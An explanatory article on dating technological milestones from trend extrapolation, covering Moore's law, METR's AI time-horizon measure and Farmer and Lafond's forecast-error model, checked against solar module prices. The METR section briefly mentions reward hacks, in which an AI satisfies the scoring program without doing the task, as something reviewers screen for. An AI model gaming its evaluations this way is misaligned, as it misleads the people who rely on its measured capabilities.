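# Forecasting when technological milestones arrive from exponential and double-exponential trends

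## How a trend is turned into a date

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits an equation to past values of some measure and extends the equation into the future. The measure might be the top speed of aircraft, the price of solar panels, the size of quantum computers or the length of the tasks that an AI system can finish. The fitted equation is a *trend model*. To get a date from it, the forecaster chooses a *milestone level*, the value at which the technology counts as having arrived, and finds the *crossing date*, when the curve reaches that level. Planners have worked this way since at least the 1950s. According to technology writer Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* on The Technium, a US Air Force office plotted speed records in 1953 and found that the curve reached orbital speed within four years.

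The best-known case is Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast for the chip industry. The magazine *Electronics* had asked Moore, who ran the research laboratory of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to electronic components over the next ten years. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were then a few years old and expensive. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) began with their cost. Adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past some point, defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much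 for at least ten years, so he concluded that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had little data. The internal paper behind his article used five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The first point on the published graph was a single transistor. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the last was a device of about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. The points fell close to a straight line on the scale he was using, and Moore (1995) wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he "just extrapolated this line another decade in time". He had not expected much precision, because he mainly wanted to persuade sceptical customers that integrated circuits would be cheap.

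The procedure consists only of fitting a line, extending it, and reading off a value. Moore read off the level for a chosen year. Someone dating a milestone uses the same line and arithmetic to find the year when a chosen level will be reached.

### The crossing-date formula

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant factor per year. On an ordinary graph, an exponential series stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to extend by eye. A *logarithmic scale* gives equal heights to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32,000 to 64,000. Exponential growth then plots as a straight line, which is easy to extend. Moore marked his vertical axis in powers of two, so each unit of height was one doubling. His line ran from 0 in 1959 (one component) through 6 in 1965 (64 components) to 16 in 1975. The figure of 65,000 is two to the sixteenth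 power, or 65,536, rounded.

The slope of such a line is easiest to grasp as a *doubling time*, the time the measure takes to double. For an exponential it never changes. If the present level is *N*₀ and the doubling time is *T* years, the level after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Set *N*(*t*) equal to the milestone level *M*, take logarithms to base 2 of both sides, and solve for *t*:

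**time to go = *T* × log₂(*M* / *N*₀)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the milestone. If the milestone is 1,000 times the present level, log₂ of 1,000 is 9.97, so the gap is about ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year and twenty years at one every two years. If a source gives an annual growth rate instead of a doubling time, the doubling time in years is *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is the growth rate as a fraction. Growth of 100% a year gives a doubling time of one year, and growth of 41% a year gives about two years. For a measure that falls, such as a price, the same method works with a halving time and the present level divided by the milestone level.

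The formula can be applied to the 64-kilobit dynamic memory chip, or DRAM. A DRAM stores each bit in one transistor and one capacitor, so this chip has about 131,000 (2^17) components in its memory cells. That is eleven doublings from 64 components in 1965, so at one doubling a year the crossing date is 1976. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest also gives 1976 as the date for this chip on the original trend, but buyers could not get one until 1979.

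### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, the forecast looked good. The most complex chips on the market fell fairly close to the line. The newest, a 16-kilobit memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had 32,000 components by Moore's count. That was half of what he had forecast, but on a logarithmic scale the shortfall was one doubling out of ten, or one year.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth in components per chip into three factors rather than simply extending the line again. Since 1959, chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, but annual doubling required about 65,000, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant removing wasted silicon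 between components. CCD memories already had their active areas side by side, with little waste left to remove, so he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. Growth would then have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone, and he expected it to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was right about the direction, but he made two errors that roughly offset each other. One was in the slope. A factor of 640 in sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. Moore had rounded the share of progress that came from chip area and finer lines down to half, which gives a doubling time of two years. In 1995 he put that share nearer 60% and said the unrounded figures would have tracked the following twenty years better. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* puts the doubling time through the 1980s and early 1990s at about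 18 months, and Moore gave the same number for part of that period in an interview.

Moore's other error was misjudging when growth would slow. Intel had bigger CCD memories in development, so he projected annual doubling for several more years before the slowdown. Then engineers found that stray particles from the packaging material were erasing bits in memory chips. CCDs suffered worst, the new products never reached the market, and the slope changed at once. Moore wrote, "I knew too much." If a forecast assumes five years of annual doubling when the actual rate is one doubling every two years, it includes two and a half doublings that never happen, and every later crossing date comes out five years too early.

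Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it at the same pace. A crossing date is therefore a *conditional forecast*, one that holds only if a stated assumption holds. For chips, the forecast itself helped drive the growth. Moore recalled that once manufacturers noticed a new generation of process technology arriving every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another. This helped sustain the trend, though not indefinitely. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey 2026) compared the transistor counts of processors from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years, and found Moore's law "definitely slowing". The data come from a collection that MIT opened to the public in November 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

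### How errors in the inputs move the date

The formula has three inputs (present level, milestone level, doubling time), and mistakes in them do not cost the same.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the milestone level and the present level, so even a large error in either changes it relatively little. If the true milestone level is ten times higher than the forecaster supposed, the wait grows by log₂ of 10, or 3.3 doublings. That adds 3.3 years at one doubling a year and 6.6 years at one every two years, whether the milestone is a hundred or a billion times the present level. Errors in the present level have the same effect. Moore's text gives 50 components for 1965, while his line passes through 64, a difference of about a third of a doubling, or four months at one doubling a year.

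An error in the doubling time is more serious because it multiplies the entire wait. Moore's rounding from 1.7 years to two lengthens the wait for a milestone a thousand times above the present level from 17 years to 20. For a milestone a million times above, the wait grows from 34 years to 40.

Which input most deserves scrutiny depends on how many doublings remain before the milestone. With ten to go, a doubling time that is wrong by a third shifts the date as much as a milestone level that is wrong by a factor of ten. With twenty to go, an error of a sixth in the doubling time has the same effect. When only two or three remain, the doubling time matters far less than the milestone level, and a tenfold disagreement over that level can more than double the wait.

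### Curves that bend upward

All of this assumes a constant doubling time. Some measures appear to curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. This is called *superexponential growth*, and forecasters mostly use two forms of it. In *double-exponential growth*, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doublings come faster and faster, but the curve is still finite at every date. *Hyperbolic growth* follows a formula that becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, because the infinitely many doubling times then add up to a finite total.

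The table starts all three curves at 1 and has each of them double in the first year, or very nearly.

| Year | Exponential: one doubling every year | Double-exponential: doublings per year rise 10% annually | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 29 |
| 6 | 64 | 210 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,800 | 40,000 |
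| 10 | 1,024 | 63,000 | infinite |

After two years, a forecaster with ordinary, noisy data could not tell the columns apart, but the exponential reaches a thousandfold gain in 10 years, the double-exponential in about 7.3 and the hyperbolic in 6.5. No physical measure becomes infinite, so the formula behind the last entry in the table must stop describing the measure at some point before year ten.

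### When, and whether

The formula gives a crossing date for any level, even an absurd one, so the date doesn't show that the milestone can be reached. Moore illustrated this with semiconductor sales, which were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On the trend of the time, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of world output by the middle of the century. He took this as proof that the growth had to level off. In his 1975 talk, he had also said that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were growing about as fast as the chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later told him that the trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. Wafers in the mid-2000s were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches.

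In 1965 Moore took the date for a chip with 65,000 components, 1975, from the trend line alone, but he had separate reasons for thinking that someone could build one. He calculated that, at the spacing manufacturers already used, the components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, on wafers that were usually an inch or more across. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to making such chips with few defects, and a flat chip would have cooling surface close to every source of heat. These arguments from geometry, manufacturing and physics would have been just as good if the number of components per chip had been doubling every five years.

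## Choosing what to measure and what level counts as the milestone

Forecasters can extrapolate several measures for most technologies. A solar panel has an efficiency and a price per watt, and an aircraft has a top speed and a cost per passenger. Performance measures suit milestones about what anyone can do at any expense. For a milestone about widespread use, a forecaster needs to extrapolate cost, or performance at a fixed cost. The Air Force's plot of speed records, for example, did not help predict when a member of the public could buy a ticket to orbit.

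Moore's 1965 measure combined complexity and cost: it was the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. A manufacturer willing to pay more per component could have built a more complex chip in the same year. In 1975 Moore compared his forecast with the most complex chips on the market, which form a slightly different series. Switching series partway along a trend can look like a change in the pace of progress.

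### Record holders or the average

A record series, which keeps only the values that beat all earlier ones, suits a milestone that a single system can reach, such as breaking a code. An average series follows the typical product, so it suits a milestone that depends on what most people use. If the typical product has a quarter of the record holder's performance and improves at the same rate, it reaches each level two doublings later, which is four years if performance doubles every two years.

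Records tend to overstate a technology's performance, because every measured value includes some luck and the highest value is likely to be a lucky one. This effect grows with the number of competitors, so records can rise faster than the technology improves when a field is attracting entrants. An average is sensitive to which products the forecaster counts, and old or cheap models that stay on sale pull it down.

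METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks record AI performance by *time horizon*, which is how long human experts need for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. In its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because they had been far from the frontier at release and would hardly affect the trend.

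The series also shows the record only among models that METR has tested. METR's page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate, and METR publishes estimates only after a model is public. An AI company may therefore pass a level privately well before the series shows it.

### A physical quantity or a test score

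Transistor counts and speeds in kilometres per hour are physical quantities, so a doubling means the same thing in any year. Much of AI progress is instead measured by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so it cannot keep growing exponentially, and a rise from 40% to 50% may not be the same size of improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which every unit is the same size. A higher score is still evidence that one system is better than another, but it is much weaker evidence of how many times better, which we need to know to calculate a doubling time.

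The time horizon is meant to avoid this by using human working time, a unit that has no ceiling and that everybody understands. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) contrast it with Moore's law, pointing out that the time horizon is still an estimate from a statistical model.

### How METR builds the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The measure starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The shortest tasks take a person seconds or minutes, and the longest many hours.

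METR then measures how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can under roughly the same conditions as the AI. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR sets aside the failures and takes the geometric mean of the *n* successful times, which is the *n*th root of their product. Successful attempts of one, two and eight hours give 2.5 hours, while an ordinary average would give 3.7, so one slow person affects the result less. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

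Next the AI attempts every task, usually six times. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the AI satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

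ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so

***t*₅₀ = 2^(α/β)**

At 80% the odds are four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

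GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how large that factor can be. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The ratio is 5.5, which gives a β of about 0.56. On that curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, so GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

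These percentages describe a mixture of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% figure also isn't a separate check on the 50% figure, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI gets better at very long tasks. The improvement flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 80% at a shorter task length.

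The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with that time. Between about two and thirty minutes, it barely rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains that look the same on a logarithmic scale. METR's January estimates put two early versions of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so part of the measured progress between them may have been relatively easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the plotted horizons have grown exponentially.

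### Measuring near the top of the range

A measure is of little use for forecasting when a technology will reach a milestone if it stops working before then. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure them only within the range of task lengths it tests. To estimate accurately the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs many tasks that the AI usually passes and many that it usually fails. Once an AI passes nearly all of the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results on the longest ones.

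The January 2026 revision was partly a response to this problem. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The larger collection narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Individual horizons also changed considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

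By February, METR (2026) was describing the expanded set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the figure literally because there were few very long tasks and their human times involved guesswork. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% while changing earlier ones less. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

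*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presented METR's next revision. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Extending the range further will be expensive, because four human attempts at a forty-hour task take 160 hours of skilled labour, and some of those attempts will fail.

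### What an error in human times does to the date

METR's standard calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest change, a factor of 2.3 up or down, came from assuming that all the human times were off in the same direction by about as much as one person typically differs from another.

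In the crossing-date formula, a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. If the true horizons are 2.3 times shorter than the forecast assumes, the milestone arrives later by the time those doublings take. If they are 2.3 times longer, it arrives earlier by the same amount. The shift is about five months at a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates, and a little over eight months at a doubling time of seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

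A 10% error in the doubling time has the same effect only when twelve doublings remain, which is a roughly 4,000-fold increase. All this applies when the milestone is defined in real expert hours. If the forecast is of the number METR will publish, a constant error in human task times affects past and future points equally and cancels out.

The error leaves the slope unchanged only if it is constant across tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for harder tasks are too short compared with those for easier ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

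### From the benchmark to the workplace

People usually care about an AI's time horizon as a sign of some milestone in the world, such as AI doing the work of a researcher, so someone has to decide what horizon corresponds to that milestone. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and staff who do know it would often be faster. The tasks are mostly about software, and they are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. AI performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

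Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that take humans two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If success rates fall as tasks get longer, that suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. The working week reported for METR's new tasks is more than ten times as long, assuming it is also a 50% figure.

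In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam found a much larger gap at 80% success. He compared benchmark horizons with internal ones taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. When he instead used the benchmark frontier of 1 September, which he put at 26.7 hours, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, equivalent to internal horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

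For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam used horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than results on METR's own tasks. He acknowledges the objections that ECI may be the wrong measure and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. The second could matter a great deal at 80%. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, whatever their length, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% of the total. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 90. The 80% horizon is also less certain statistically. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The tenfold gap at 50% is probably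 the better guide, though it rests on figures for different models and tasks.

The table converts these discrepancies into months.

| Discrepancy | Factor | Months at a four-month doubling time | Months at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 1.28–1.47 | 1.4–2.2 | 2.5–3.9 |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6, bottom to top of its interval (Cotra) | 12 | 15 | 25 |
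| Benchmark against OpenAI's internal work, 80% success (Naam) | 33 | 20 | 35 |
| Benchmark against Google's internal work, 80% success (Naam) | 41 | 21 | 38 |

Defenders of the measure can point out that even if the benchmark overstates the horizon tenfold, the forecast date is off by only about two years at the slower rate. A gap between benchmark and workplace performance would then delay a milestone without changing the general picture. This argument holds only if the gap stays the same size. Naam contends that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period from which to judge a growth rate, but if he is right, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark's crossing date will not correct for the gap.

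Another defence is that METR found similar exponential trends on benchmarks in other domains, though at very different levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* replies that these benchmarks share the same faults, since many rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same article quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Both views can be right, because the best available measure may still be a poor guide to ordinary work.

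In its November revision, METR tested some of what the older tasks left out. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the design work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades like these. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check, Newsroom America reported.

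A forecaster can sometimes avoid the conversion by measuring something closer to the milestone. If the milestone is a doubling of research speed, the natural measure is speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compares one AI with another, it does not show how much faster a researcher works with either model than without AI. Forecasters would also need more than one such comparison to establish a trend.

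### Setting a usable milestone level

A milestone level should be public before the data arrive, in enough detail that someone else could tell whether the technology had reached it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) declared the goal met by the company's own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so systems that finish one in ten such tasks and systems that finish nine in ten might both qualify. On GPT-5's curve, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two and a half doublings, or ten months at a four-month doubling time.

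A forecast about a benchmark should also specify the benchmark's version. For example, a forecast that an AI would reach a three-hour time horizon would have been wrong for GPT-5 on METR's original tasks but right on the January version.

The level must also be observable. A hundred-hour horizon was a poor choice while METR's measurements were unreliable above sixteen hours. Milestones inside companies are even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders could therefore read METR's main conclusions but could not retrace how it had reached them.

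Nobody knows exactly what horizon an AI would need to run a research project, so it is best to give the level as a range, perhaps from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000. That range spans a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, it spreads the crossing date over nearly two years, even if the trend is exactly right.

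## Fitting an exponential and estimating its error

After choosing a measure and a milestone level, a forecaster can fit a trend to the past values. The trend will miss some of them, and the likely error in the forecast depends on whether such deviations last. After a poor year, a technology may catch up with its old trend or stay behind it. The two standard ways of fitting an exponential make different assumptions about which will happen.

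### Two ways to fit the same exponential

Both methods work with the logarithm of the measure, on which exponential growth is a straight line. Call the logarithm in year *t* *y*ₜ. In a *trend regression*, the forecaster draws the line

*y*ₜ = *a* + *μt* + *e*ₜ

where *a* is the height of the line in year 0, *μ* is its slope and *e*ₜ is the gap between the actual value and the line. Least squares gives the *a* and *μ* that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. The usual assumption is that the gaps are independent, so a value above the line this year gives no information about next year's.

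In a *random walk with drift*, the forecaster works from one year to the next:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Each year the series changes by a constant *μ*, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*ₜ. The series does not return to an earlier trend line after a shock, so today's level includes every shock since the start. The estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, so this equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them.

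Suppose a measure doubles every year from 1 in year 0 to 16 in year 4, then stays at 16 in year 5. Counted in doublings, the series is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The least-squares line reaches 4.48 in year 5, well above the actual 4. The table compares the two forecasts. Its last two rows give the standard error, which is the typical size of a miss.

| | Trend regression | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
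| Growth in doublings per year | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Level in year 5 from which the forecast starts | 22 | 16 |
| Forecast for year 6 | 40 | 28 |
| Forecast for year 10 | 434 | 256 |
| Crossing date for a milestone level of 1,024 | year 11.4 | year 12.5 |
| Standard error one year ahead, in doublings | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Standard error ten years ahead, in doublings | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The regression forecast more than doubles the measure in a single year because it starts from the fitted line, and so assumes that the measure will return to its trend within that year. The random walk forecast starts from the last value, so it never recovers the growth missed in the flat year.

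The regression and the random walk have almost equal errors one year ahead, but ten years ahead the random walk's error is more than twice as large. Both errors grow because a mistake in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. The random walk's error also grows because each year's shock adds to the earlier ones. If the forecaster knew the true slope, the regression would be off by about 0.35 doublings at any distance, because only the target year's deviation from the trend would matter. The random walk would be off by 0.45 doublings after one year and 1.4 after ten.

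The choice of starting point matters with real data too. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a trend line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years, partly because materials cost more, so the line ended below the latest figure and the forecast dropped sharply in its first year. Industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and it was. A random walk forecast, which starts from the latest figure, would have started too high.

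### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

One solar episode is not enough to show which model is better. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk on many technologies. They collected 66 series of yearly costs, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than 50% a year, while the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year.

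They then made *hindcasts*, forecasts that use data only up to some past date, so they could check them against what followed. For every possible date in every series, they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, which takes six years of data, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose a short window to get as many as possible. On average, the random walk forecast better than a trend regression, especially over short horizons.

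To judge whether the errors were larger than they should be, Farmer and Lafond needed to know what size to expect. Let *K* be the standard deviation of one year's shock, *m* the number of yearly changes in the window, and *τ* the horizon in years. The variance of the forecast error, which is the square of the standard error, is then

**variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)**

The *τ* term comes from future shocks. Each has variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add, so *τ* years of them contribute *τK*². The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies that average by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². More data shrinks only this term. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data window, and at longer horizons the drift term is larger.

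The table gives the square root of the bracket, which is the standard error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

| Yearly changes in the window (*m*) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

In practice the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same changes. This raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated *K*, by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The factor is 2 with five changes and 1.07 with 33. The errors then follow Student's *t* distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution.

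Farmer and Lafond used the formula to pool their results across technologies. Averaging the raw errors would mean little, because a 30% error is very large for milk but trivial for DNA sequencing. They therefore divided each error by the estimated *K* for that technology and by the square root of *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. If the model is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same *t* distribution.

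The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Yearly averages can produce this effect by themselves, since a price jump in November raises one year's average slightly and the following year's fully. In the corrected model, a fraction *θ* of each shock recurs a year later, and the variance becomes

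variance = *K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

When *θ* = 0, this reduces to the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond settled on *θ* = 0.63, which multiplies the variance by about 1.9 for long windows and horizons, so the standard errors in the table grow by nearly 40%.

They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match in overall size is no evidence for the model. It is better evidence that this single value fitted all 20 horizons and that the pooled errors had the predicted distribution. When they instead averaged the estimates of *θ* from individual series, they got 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time. This hardly matters to someone who only wants an accurate margin of error, but it is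 a reason to be cautious about interpreting *θ* itself.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with *K* equal to roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant, so an error measured in years of progress is broadly similar for fast and slow technologies. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

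### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, the panels without their installation. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes in the natural logarithm of the cost, they estimated a drift of −0.10, which is a fall of about 10% a year, and a *K* of 0.15. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

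A hand calculation reproduces that figure. Seventeen years of drift lower the logarithm of the price by 1.7, which takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15. With *τ* = 17, *m* = 33 and *θ* = 0.63, the corrected formula gives a variance of 47.4 × *K*², or a standard error of 1.03. The price would fail to fall only if the forecast of its logarithm were too low by at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard errors. In a normal distribution, the chance of that is 5%.

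For 2026, the same calculation gives a central forecast of 22 cents in 2013 dollars, with about a two-thirds chance of a price between 9 and 53 cents. The price-reporting company OPIS put standard Chinese export modules, known as TOPCon, at 8.9 cents in May 2025 (pv magazine, 2025). The benchmark was 10.9 cents at the end of July 2026 (*Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure*, 2026). At the end of September, export prices for these modules were still below their early-July level (Shanghai Metals Market, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026).

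US prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so 10.9 cents is about 8 cents in the 2013 dollars used in the forecast. Real prices fell by about 16% a year instead of 10%. The outcome is 1.2 standard errors below the central forecast. Under the model, a price that low or lower had about an 11% chance. The outcome is therefore reasonably consistent with the stated uncertainty, but the point forecast was poor, since the central line does not reach 8 cents until about 2036.

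How accurate the forecast looks also depends on the market. American buyers paid 34.4 cents a watt in the first quarter of 2026, about three times the European and Chinese prices, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about 25 cents in 2013 dollars, slightly above the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from market-research firms, and no single series continues their figures. The long-run chart in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, the latest of which is a benchmark for modules sold in Europe.

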